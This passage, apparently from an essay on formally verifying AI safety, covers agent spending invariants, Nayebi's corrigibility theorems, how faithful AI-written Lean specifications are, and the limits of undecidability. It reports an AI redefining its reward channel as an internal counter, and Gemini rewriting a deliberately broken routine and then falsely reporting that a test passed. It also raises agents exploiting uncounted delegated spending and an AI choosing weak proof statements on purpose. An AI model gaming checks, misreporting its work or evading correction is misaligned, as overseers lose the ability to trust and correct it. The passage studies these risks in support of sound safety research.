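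With money, the same check can fail. Suppose two sub-agents share the budget of 10, each with its own proposal and flag. When $u$ is 7, both propose a cost of 3. Both are approved, because $7+3\le 10$. After the first payment $u$ is 10, and after the second it is 13. Each sub-agent's condition, "if approved, then $u+c\le 10$", held until the other one paid. To prevent this, an approval has to reserve the money. The invariant becomes that $u$ plus all approved but unpaid costs is at most 10, and the approval step must check that sum.

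Real agents make this mistake. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of language-model agents overrunning their budgets, and found this kind of race between sub-agents in 11 incidents. In an experiment, a careless version of the program exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while three careful versions never did. Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, prevents code from copying a budget or using it twice, so the careless version doesn't compile.

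The small example also assumes that a purchase costs exactly what the agent proposed. The price of a call to a language model depends on how much the model writes, so Khan's library reserves an estimate, by default four to six times the actual cost. The limit holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider reports usage truthfully. The limit can fail for reasoning models, whose providers also charge for hidden text that the library can't bound in advance. Khan does not settle whether the compiled program behaves as its source code does.

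Researchers have begun to check statements of this kind about AI agents in Lean. *PerMIT* (2026) includes a theorem about the actions of agents with long-term memory. One version assumes the agent starts with an empty memory, and a more general version allows any starting state that satisfies the invariant. The general version therefore still applies when an operator restarts the agent from a saved state, provided that state satisfies the invariant. The probability bounds are still proved only on paper. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also uses Lean for its core theorems, but Lean does not check that the hooks meant to intercept an agent's actions catch all of them.

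### A schema for "tries to be Friendly"

Yudkowsky's theorem needs a definition of "always try to be Friendly" that is as exact as the one for the spending limit. His list of what it must cover suggests a general form. Let $h_t$ be everything the AI has observed and done up to step $t$. A learning rule $L$ turns this history into a world model $m_t$. An identification rule $V$ finds the things in the model that Friendliness concerns, such as people, and returns a way of valuing possible outcomes. A choice rule $D$ then returns the set of acceptable actions. The property is that, for every sequence of observations and every step $t$,

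$$a_t\in D\big(m_t,\,V(m_t)\big),\qquad\text{where } m_t=L(h_t).$$

For the agent that estimates the firm's spending from bank statements, $L$ adds up the statements, $V$ picks out the total, and $D$ allows any purchase that keeps this total within 1,000 dollars. The formula has the form of a safety property because the AI violates it at the first step where it takes an action outside the allowed set. The formula doesn't require the model to be correct, which fits the word "try". But a computer can check it only if all three rules are fully defined.

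The learning rule is the most fully specified part. Probability theory gives an exact rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and Hutter's AIXI applies it with almost no restriction on what the world may be like. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of $\ell$ bits the initial weight $2^{-\ell}$, and discards the ones that contradict the evidence. No computer can carry this out in full. AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world it models, so it may drop an anvil on its own head, as Yudkowsky remarked in his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. There is no accepted definition this general for an agent that has limited computing power and is part of the world.

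Formal definitions of the choice rule exist too. The standard one is to maximise expected value:

$$D(m,v)=\arg\max_a\sum_\omega m(\omega\mid a)\,v(\omega),$$

where $m(\omega\mid a)$ is the probability that the model gives to outcome $\omega$ after action $a$, and $v(\omega)$ is the value of that outcome. An AI can't score every possible action, though, so a usable definition has to say how far from the best an action may be. For finding routes on a map this is possible: a search method called weighted A* returns a path whose cost is within a known factor of the cheapest. Nobody knows such a factor for planning in general. It isn't settled that the AI should maximise expected value in the first place, and in a 2004 mailing-list reply Yudkowsky wanted a definition that did not assume it. The unsolved problem about self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities also concerns this rule.

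Most of the remaining work is on the identification rule. AIXI has an exact one, which is to read the number arriving on the reward channel, but that rule led to an AI raising its own counter. A better rule would have to find the user, for example, inside whatever model the AI has learned, and the builders must write the rule before they know what that model will look like. Nothing guarantees that a learned model of the physical world will label people the way a bank statement labels its total. Researchers have proposed rules, but nobody has shown that any of them picks out the right things in a model an AI has learned.

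An AI that only gives advice needs the same definitions. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched such an AI in a few lines of code. It would construct a utility function from the user's request, predict the outcome of every action and report the best one. Yudkowsky replied that the sketch doesn't specify the AI's grasp of the user's wishes ($V$), its world model ($L$) or its planner ($D$). The sketch also doesn't specify the component needed to explain the plan to the user.

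### Nayebi's theorems about accepting correction

A more modest property might need fewer of the missing definitions. One candidate is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that a safety layer gives an agent this property in "non-hostile universes", those without forces strong enough to break the layer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) works from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. They require that the AI shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from asking, does not try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its task.

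The basic theorem concerns a game of one round. An assistant that sees only part of the world can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. Nayebi scores the round with five utilities:

- $U_1$ is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off.
- $U_2$ is 0 if the assistant expects the off switch to work as well after its move as before, and negative otherwise.
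- $U_3$ is +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$ is 0 if the assistant expects no change in a list of other measures of the world, and falls towards −1 as the expected change grows.
- $U_5$ is the value of the task's outcome, between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximises $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$, where the weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and also satisfy

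$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\tfrac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $|c|$ is the size of the smallest penalty that $U_4$ can impose. If $B$ and $|c|$ are both 1, the weights 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 are sufficient. The worst round in which the assistant waits includes a lie, the largest side effects and the worst outcome, and it scores $8-4-3-1=0$. The best round in which it acts without permission scores $-8+4+1=-3$, so waiting always scores higher. Similar comparisons show that telling the truth scores higher than lying, and avoiding side effects scores higher than causing them. An assistant that maximises the sum exactly will satisfy all the criteria except the one about successors, which doesn't arise in a single round.

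The theorem shows that no task with a reward within the bound $B$ can make disobedience worthwhile. This is useful, but it follows fairly directly from rewarding obedience most. The shutdown itself is part of the game's rules, which move the game to a state where the assistant is off when the human answers "off".

Nayebi also allows for mistakes. Suppose the learned utility is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and the assistant's policy falls short of the best one by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$. With the weights above, the probability that the assistant acts without permission, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most $\tfrac53(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$. If the errors are 0.01 for the policy and 0.005 for the utility, this bound is 5%. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, which is an average,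 but the theorem requires the limit to hold for every possible history, which is much harder to achieve. A learned utility can be accurate on average and badly wrong in rare situations, and an agent that maximises it has an incentive to bring those situations about.

A corrigible assistant can still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything when every available action is bad. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant, meaning that they switch the assistant off whenever, given what they know, letting it act looks worse than stopping it.

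Over many rounds the results become much weaker. The proof only works if the assistant cares little about the future, so that later rewards can't outweigh obedience now. Nayebi puts the limit on the discount factor, the weight of the next round relative to the current one, at one-third in the most favourable case. But the paper's own conditions require it to be below one-ninth, because the five weighted terms can add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, while the safety margin for side effects is at most $\alpha_4$. For assistants that care more about the future, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards.

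The paper also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. It bounds the probability that the meter passes a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds by $e^{-\lambda^2/2T}$. Since $\lambda$ is at most 1, this bound is always at least about 61%, and for a level of 0.5 over 1,000 rounds it is 99.99%. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds requires the expected value of the task to be at least $B$ in every round. But $B$ is also the maximum, and at that value the formula allows no error.

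The game supplies much of the schema's identification rule, because it defines a set of world states and, for each sentence the assistant can say, the situations in which that sentence is true. For real language models, Nayebi suggests stand-ins, such as tests of factual accuracy in place of $U_3$, and acknowledges that extending them to agents that work for hours will take richer data. Successors are corrigible because the builders make every copy inherit the five utilities. If an attacker can alter a copy, no general procedure can decide whether that copy will ever misbehave, so Nayebi limits the check to a fixed number of steps.

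The definition behind $U_2$ also contains a mistake. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as all the states that result when the assistant switches itself off, or when it waits and the human answers "off". The switch counts as working if waiting and then answering "off" leads to a shutdown state. By definition it always does, even if someone has cut the wire and the assistant carries on running, so $U_2$ is 0 whatever the assistant does. A proof checker would have accepted this definition. The one-round theorem still holds, because $U_1$ already makes the assistant wait, but we can't learn anything about the switch from its conclusion that $U_2$ is 0.

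## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker would have accepted Nayebi's faulty definition of a working off switch. It would also accept the theorem in Yudkowsky's 2005 example, where an AI proved to maximise its "reward channel" redefines the channel as an internal counter. The builders had meant the signal from a big green button attached to the machine, and a better definition might rule out the counter. But Yudkowsky added that the result would be no better if everything worked exactly as Hutter's paper specifies. The AI would then rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for human lives. In that case the definition would match what the builders intended, but the intention itself would be mistaken.

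A statement that is too weak can go unnoticed, because its proof passes the checker just as a proof of the right statement would. Most other failures are easier to notice: the checker rejects a proof with a gap, and nobody can prove a statement that is too strong, so people go back to find out why. Weak statements are also easier to prove, so the proof often comes sooner. Anyone who keeps rewording a statement until a proof goes through is likely to drift towards a weak one. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all.

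### Spending that the counter misses

The purchasing agent's theorem has a gap of this kind. It establishes that $u$, the amount used, never passes 10 units of 100 dollars. Suppose the firm now lets the agent call a helper program, which books couriers and pays them from the same account. The programmer adds one more input to the model:

```lean
-- added to Input:
  | delegate (k : Nat)      -- the helper pays k units
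-- added to step:
  | .delegate _ => s        -- the agent's own state stays as it was
```

The proof needs one more case, for delegation. Delegating doesn't change $u$, $c$ or the flag, so the invariant still holds and Lean accepts the theorem. But the agent can now spend 5,000 dollars of the firm's money by delegating 50 units of courier bookings, and $u$ will still be 0.

The new line correctly describes the agent's memory. The mistake is reading $u$ as the firm's spending, when it is only a number that the agent keeps. Even an agent with no malicious aim could learn that delegated orders are never refused, if its builders trained it to get orders delivered.

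### What the available checks catch

One way to test a formal statement is to try it on cases with known answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, did this for 164 short programming problems, with specifications written for the proof assistant Rocq. They filled in a particular input and output and looked for a proof that the specification accepts the pair. For each problem, the specification should accept about 756 correct outputs and reject 10 wrong ones, which they produced by putting small errors into a correct program. A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order would wrongly accept the empty list as the sorted version of any list.

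If the specification can be proved to accept a wrong output, then the specification is too weak. Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence of a flaw, because the specification may be fine and the prover not good enough.

A cut wire would have been a good test case for Nayebi's definition. For the spending limit, a good test case would be a history in which the helper pays out 50 units. The theorem allows this history, so the test would expose the gap, but somebody has to think of the helper first, and a programmer who had thought of it would probably have counted its payments. Breaking the program on purpose wouldn't reveal this gap either. If the programmer deletes the check from the approval step, the proof fails, which shows that the theorem isn't empty but doesn't show that the helper's payments are uncounted.

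Software can look for empty statements, such as those whose hypotheses contradict each other, so that anything follows from them, or those whose conclusion is always true. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran such checks on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The collections contained about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately, and the checks found 398 faults that a machine could certify. Half of these were problems that one collection had entered as axioms, so a prover could cite the answer. In another problem, the translator had expressed "$N$ is the smallest period of this sequence" as "no number below $N$ is a period". Every sequence has period 0, so no sequence satisfied the hypothesis and the theorem was empty.

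The theorem about the purchasing agent could easily have been empty. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and $2-3$ equals 0. If the firm had written its limit as "the remaining budget, $10-u$, never falls below 0", the theorem would hold for every agent, including one that spends a million dollars. The checkers flag this kind of subtraction. They would not flag $u\le 10$, because it does restrict $u$.

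A more demanding check is to prove something that should follow from the formal statement. If the firm's limit works, an account that starts with 50 units should never fall below 40 through the agent's purchases. To state this in Lean, the programmer must add the account balance to the model and specify how each input changes it. Executing a purchase lowers the balance by $c$, and delegating lowers it by $k$. The programmer then can't complete the proof for the "delegate" case, even though nobody had suspected the helper.

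This works only if the helper is in the model. If the programmer left it out, the theorem about the balance can also be proved, and only a comparison with the running system can reveal the omission. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) recommends running the same tests on the original software and on its formal model, as one of its writers did for a messaging protocol called GossipSub. The comparison matters more when an AI writes the model. The post describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately broken sorting routine. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that it had passed.

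Two people can also formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove that each version implies the other. If one wrote about $u$ and the other about the balance, the proof fails and they have to find out why. The check misses the mistake if both wrote about $u$, because their versions are then equivalent. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, compared Lean translations of mathematical statements in this way. Of 183 pairs of translations that had already passed another check, their software proved 113 equivalent and couldn't settle the other 70. They also point out that different language models tend to make the same errors, so two AI-written versions are less independent than they look.

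Even with all of these checks, people still have to do some reading. Miranda argues for proof checkers on the grounds that this reading can be short. Few people could audit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement takes one line, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean version expresses it. However, Lean versions depend on definitions, which depend on further definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that identifies which definitions a reviewer has to read. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows every definition that the statement uses, then everything those definitions use, and so on. It skips whatever appears only inside the proof of a theorem, because the proof checker has already checked the proof.

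The tool shortens some lists much more than others. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it cut the list from 227 items to 14. For eight results in a project on prime numbers, it removed over 99% of the items. But in a project on the security of digital signatures, where most of the material is definitions, it removed only 27% on average, and for one theorem it cut the list from nine items to eight. Yanahama and Sannai counted items and did not measure how long people took to review them.

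The spending limit is like the signatures, because the tool would remove the invariant but keep `State`, `start`, `Input` and `step`, which are nearly the whole model. A theorem about Friendliness would probably be similar, since most of the difficulty is in defining how the AI forms beliefs, what its goals refer to and how it chooses. Miranda's argument is right about Fermat but is much less reassuring about a theorem like that.

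Reviewers also miss errors. One statement that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the hypotheses but lacks the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false. Three reviewers scored the translation 2, 5 and 10 out of 10. *Lean Atlas* would not have pointed them to the cause, because it treats the library as trusted and leaves it off the list.

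### How often AI models write the wrong statement

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-5.2, using a search tool and error messages from Lean, translated 198 of them into statements that Lean accepted as well-formed. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of these translations (27%) did not express the original statement. One replaced a condition on every loop in a region with a condition that does not depend on the loop and is always true.

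Much of the unfaithful translation came from giving the model Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that Lean accepted, and two AI judges rejected 9 of those as unfaithful. With the error messages, it produced 203 that Lean accepted, and the judges rejected 76. The number of translations that passed both checks also rose, from 45 to 127, so the feedback helped overall. But Lean's messages only concern whether a statement is well-formed, and a model can fix the errors by changing what the statement means.

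Newer models do far better. About 95% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced without tools passed Lean's checks. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by two other AI runs found real errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the 27% is not the current rate for textbook mathematics.

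Specifications for programs come closer to what an AI's builders would need. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models English requirements and C programs meant to fulfil them, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. Each model wrote a valid specification that was classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Many of the other specifications were malformed or too complicated to classify. The dangerous ones were those that let a faulty program pass verification. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of these, and 27 of them followed the program's error instead of the requirement. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the results worse.

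Yang and colleagues report a similar figure, 28% for the best of the six models they tested, but theirs is the share of specifications that passed every test. Their prover confirmed only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written for the same problems, so we can infer little from the 28% about how many of that model's other specifications were wrong.

These studies measure unintentional mistakes. An AI with something to gain from a weak statement could choose one whose weakness reviewers are likely to miss. For this reason, one commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, hoping that any remaining errors will at least be random.

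### Wei Dai's objection from cryptography

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had published an attack on the SSH2 protocol, feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or the formal notion of safety behind it, would then turn out to be wrong. This often happens with "security" in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to define it. He expected Friendliness to be harder, and expected that there wouldn't be decades to refine the definitions. The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the part of Karnofsky's 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute that quotes Dai's comment.

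A correct security proof can leave out a disastrous attack. The proof for Rabin's encryption system did not cover an attacker who gets the user to decrypt a chosen message. The system encrypts a message by squaring it modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, so decrypting means finding a square root. Rabin proved that anyone with a method for this could factor $n$. They would pick a random number $x$, square it and apply the method to the result. A square normally has four roots modulo $n$, and the method's input doesn't reveal which of them is $x$. Half the time, then, the method returns a root $y$ other than $x$ and $-x$, and $x-y$ shares exactly one prime factor with $n$. An attacker who gets the user to decrypt the square can factor $n$ in the same way. For example, with $n=77$ and $x=10$, the square is 23. If the root returned is 45, the difference is 35, and the greatest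 common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.

The attack that Rivest noticed uses the same calculation, except that the user does the decrypting instead of the method. The attacker sends 23 as if it were an encrypted message, gets the user to reveal the decryption, and factors $n$. The proof was valid, but it also showed how to break the system. Cryptographers later included attacks of this kind in their definitions of security. MIRI mentions another gap from 1998, nearly two decades after Rabin's proof, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA encryption using the error messages returned after failed attempts.

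Another commenter asked Dai why Friendliness should resemble cryptography rather than ordinary algorithms, whose correctness proofs seem to fail less often. Dai suggested that those proofs fail less often because testing eliminates most incorrect algorithms before anyone tries to prove them correct, and because correctness is easier to define for an algorithm than security is for a system. He thought Friendliness looked worse than security on both counts.

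Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the risk. Even if the formal statement captured the programmers' values perfectly, those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. The AI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

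The usual reply in the thread was that Friendliness is hard, but an AI built without trying for it is almost certain to be worse. Some commenters doubted this because a small mistake, such as a reversed sign, could turn an almost Friendly AI into one that actively produces what people hate. Neither side had much evidence. Dai's comparison shows how definitions of security improved, mostly because people broke systems and published the attacks. A firm can improve a spending limit in the same way, by losing some money and correcting the model, but the builders of a very powerful AI might not get the chance to correct theirs.

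### Asking the AI to check the statement

Yudkowsky's 2005 post proposed an answer to this worry. He called the link between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable", and he didn't want to set an invariant and leave it to run without correction. He wanted a proof that the AI's code obeys the invariant, but he also wanted the AI to check the invariant against what its programmers meant. It would model them as fallible people whose thinking had led to its design, so it could look for places where they had written something other than what they meant. Designed this way, the purchasing agent would work out that the firm cares about its bank balance, and it would report the helper as a mistake in the specification instead of using it.

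Yudkowsky left the proposal unfinished, and wrote in the same post that he was still trying to figure it out. The check requires a formal account of what the programmers intended and of what counts as a mistake, which is another specification that somebody could get wrong. He saw this regress and wanted the framework to also describe itself, so that the AI could confirm that the check was the one people had meant. But a person would still have to write the first version, and an error in it could also hide the evidence of that error. The proposal also depended on the first of his four problems, because the permitted kind of invariant has to be able to express whatever the translation from human intentions produces. An AI already maximising its internal counter has no reason to report the counter as a mistake, so the check has to guide the AI before the faulty invariant does.

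AI models now do a limited version of this job. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for faults in Lean statements, given the English originals. It found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together identified 47 of 57 translations that most human reviewers had judged unfaithful. They also objected to four translations that the reviewers had approved, and Lean confirmed errors in two of them. In both studies, the models had a written English statement to compare with the Lean version, but the programmers of a Friendly AI would first have to write one.

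## Finding the proof

Once the builders have a formal statement they trust, they still need to prove it. Computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't work out, doesn't make this hopeless for an AI, though many people believe it does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a general AI as safe, however good hardware and methods become. The theorems behind this argument are correct, but they are about a harder task than the one the builders face.

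### What no procedure can do

Turing's 1936 result, in its modern form, is that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. Someone could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. $D$ loops forever if $H$ predicts that it will halt, and halts otherwise. Either way, $H$ is wrong about $D$.

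In 1953 Henry Rice proved a much more general theorem. If some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program's function has that property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to safety, arguing that safety depends on what a system does and not on how its code is written.

Rice's theorem doesn't quite fit, because it covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. Overspending happens during a run, and two agents could deliver the same final report even though only one overspent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes an earlier result by Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle questions about traits such as being contained or moral. Kang and Kim avoid the theorem and use the halting problem directly. Applied to the purchasing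 agent, their argument takes any program $M$ and builds an agent that simulates $M$ without buying anything, then pays out 5,000 dollars as soon as the simulation halts. This agent overspends if and only if $M$ halts. A procedure that sorted all agents into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument works only if the simulation neither breaks the rule nor prevents the later payment from breaking it. The rule "no payment in the first 1,000 steps" fails the second condition, because a long simulation delays the payment past step 1,000, when the rule no longer forbids it. Anyone can determine whether an agent obeys this rule by running the agent for 1,000 steps on every input it could read in that time. But the argument does work for a permanent spending limit, which is what the firm wants.

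Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, cited a proof that halting is decidable in principle on any machine with finite memory, which includes every real computer. A machine with finitely many states must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. This is of little practical use because a real computer has too many states to list.

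Gumbau Mezquita has a further answer, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. To prove this, we can record the run of a program as a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell, and write a sentence that is true only of tables recording a run that halts. Some finite table makes this sentence true exactly if the program halts, and no procedure can decide that for every program. So finiteness doesn't help a verifier that has to cover every possible finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed finite machine is decidable, though possibly only with an enormous amount of computation, but replies that an AI able to rewrite itself might turn into any of the others. That is a reason to worry about its later versions,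 which need their own argument, but it doesn't show that the starting state has no proof.

### Why a particular program can have a proof

The agent that simulates $M$ is hard to judge because nobody knows whether $M$ halts. No one who wanted a safe purchasing agent would build one that way. The agent with the approval flag has a short proof because its code compares each purchase with the limit before approving it, and the proof only has to follow that comparison.

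Gumbau Mezquita sums up the case against verifying a fixed system as a trilemma: no verifier can be infallible, certify every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time all at once. Builders who rely on formal proof give up certifying every safe system. Their checker rejects any program that comes without a proof, even a safe one, and the programmer then has to rewrite it. Programmers already put up with this from the Rust compiler, on which Khan's budget library depends. It rejects some harmless programs along with the ones that would use a budget twice.

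Some safe programs can't be proved safe in the theory their builders use. Suppose an agent searches through all possible proofs in a theory $T$ and pays out 5,000 dollars if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If $T$ is consistent, the agent never pays and is safe. But a proof in $T$ that the agent never pays would lead to a proof in $T$ that $T$ is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger theory can prove this agent safe, but it can't prove the safety of a similar agent that searches for contradictions in the stronger theory itself.

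Omohundro has written that if a system guarantees a safety property, there is a formal proof of it. The contradiction-hunting agent is a counterexample for any fixed theory, but it is safe only because of a fact about $T$ that has nothing to do with purchasing. Omohundro's statement is more reasonable as a claim about engineering. Someone who designs a system to be safe normally has a reason for thinking it is, and if the reason is good, they can probably turn it into a proof.

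Even a better prover has this limit. Kang and Kim consider any search that proposes candidate proofs, checks each one, and gives up after a number of attempts that a program can calculate in advance. Any proof the search reports is correct, but it gives up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions, and the search would then decide correctly for every statement whether it has a proof, which is impossible. This holds even for a model trained on every proof ever written. Training improves the order in which the search tries candidates, so it finds more proofs before it gives up.

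So if the prover fails, the builders don't know whether their design is unsafe or the search was too short. They can also search for a violation while they search for a proof. If either exists, two exhaustive searches without a time limit will eventually find it, though this may take longer than a lifetime. For the contradiction-hunting agent, neither search would ever end (assuming $T$ is consistent). Builders who get stuck can usually do better by changing the design until the reason for its safety is easier to prove.

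### How engineers did it by hand

Yudkowsky modeled the search for a proof on chip design. In 2006 he described how engineers verified a chip with 155 million transistors. An engineer chooses the next lemma, an intermediate statement on the way to the theorem. A complex program then generates a formal proof of the lemma, and a simple program checks every step.

People had to choose the lemmas because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If 20 rules could apply at each step, a ten-step proof would have $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. If an engineer supplies the statement that should hold halfway through, the program has to find two five-step proofs, each with 3.2 million possible sequences. For the purchasing agent, the useful intermediate statement is the invariant, and once somebody has thought of it, each remaining case takes a line or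 two to prove.

Human mathematicians could find much deeper proofs than the programs could, but they worked informally and made mistakes. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might both invent large designs and verify each step with extreme reliability. He thought this was one way an AI could keep its goals stable through many changes to itself.

Writing proofs by hand took an enormous amount of work. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs. For most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs needed to eliminate them, and the cost of the bugs fell on users anyway.

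Mathematicians had the same problem when Thomas Hales and his collaborators formalised his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. A few hundred printed pages became roughly half a million lines of code, and the checker went through hundreds of millions of elementary steps, more than one person could read in a lifetime.

### What AI provers can do

Language models are well suited to finding proofs because a wrong attempt does little harm. The checker rejects it (unless the checker has a bug), and the model tries again.

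Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, used "vericoding" to mean having an AI turn a human-written formal specification into a program and a proof that the program meets it. On a benchmark that Tegmark's group had just published, models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny and the Rust tool, Verus, pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, while Lean generally needs more of the proof spelled out, which probably explains part of the difference. Proving that existing code meets its specification is easier, and success on that task had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

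A few months later the Lean figure was badly out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, took 423 of the benchmark's Lean specifications and got GPT-5.4 to solve 95.0% of them. They come from three collections:

- **Bignum** has 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, of the kind cryptographic software uses.
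- **VerifiedCogen** has 172 tasks on whether programs use memory safely and return the right results.
- **Verina** has 189 small tasks on data structures, algorithms and mathematical properties.

We can't compare the 95.0% directly with the 27%, because the 27% covers the whole Lean part of the benchmark. But Yao also ran GPT-5.4 on the same 423 specifications using nearly the same procedure as in 2025. The model got five attempts, with its reasoning switched off, and each time was given only its last program and Lean's error messages. It solved 24.6%, not much more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved the year before. In the new setup, the model could reason before answering, had a record of its earlier attempts and could search Lean's mathematical library. It got up to 50 calls, each either a search or an attempt.

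| Collection | 2025-style procedure | New setup, 10 calls | New setup, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bignum | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% |
| VerifiedCogen | 33.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Verina | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| All 423 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |

So most of the improvement came from how Yao used the model. At list prices, the runs with up to ten calls cost about 65 dollars for the whole set, or 15 cents per specification, excluding the charge for rereading earlier parts of the conversation. By comparison, half a day of an expert's time costs hundreds of dollars, though the tasks are far smaller than an operating-system kernel.

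The results on large-number arithmetic also show that stopping early can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 tasks after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests that the model may commit to a strategy in its first few attempts and take a long time to drop it.

Yao then tried to automate the engineer's old role. One copy of the model chose strategies and decided which partial proofs to build on, and other copies tried to complete them. With the same 50 calls, this solved only 67.8% of the tasks. A later version, which could return to a copy's whole line of work, used fewer tokens and did well on tasks of medium difficulty, but a single copy working without interruption still did better on the hardest ones. In these experiments, nobody needed to choose the lemmas for the model, and making that choice a separate job often worsened the results.

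Ordinary software is harder. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) started from tests programmers wrote for real Python projects. In each test, the programmer states a general rule, such as "sorting a list keeps all its items", and a tool tries the rule on random inputs. *FVSpec* used an AI to translate these rules into Lean as theorems to prove or disprove. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on average 70% of a sample rated easy and 49% of a sample rated hard. Newer models would probably do better. Some of the problems may also be impossible to settle, because 41% of the full collection has only a placeholder where the Lean version of the program should be.

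AI can also find new proofs in mathematics. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, by a model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Many come with proofs in Lean. But there are far fewer manuscripts than problems, and a failed search doesn't show that a problem has no solution.

### What the builders still have to supply

Quick proofs make it practical to design an AI around what its builders can prove. When a proof took half a day per line of code, a late change to the design could waste years of work. Now the builders could try many versions of a component, run a prover on each, and keep one that it proves safe.

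The prover still needs a statement to prove. Yao's model received a finished specification for each of the 423 tasks. Dougherty and colleagues had to produce theirs, and their AI translators succeeded for only 35% of the tests, even though the programmers had already written each rule as code. The translators had to model Python in Lean. They also had to handle code that uses databases, clocks and network connections, and they represented these with placeholders that could stand for any behaviour. An AI that acts in the world would depend on such things much more than a typical Python function does.

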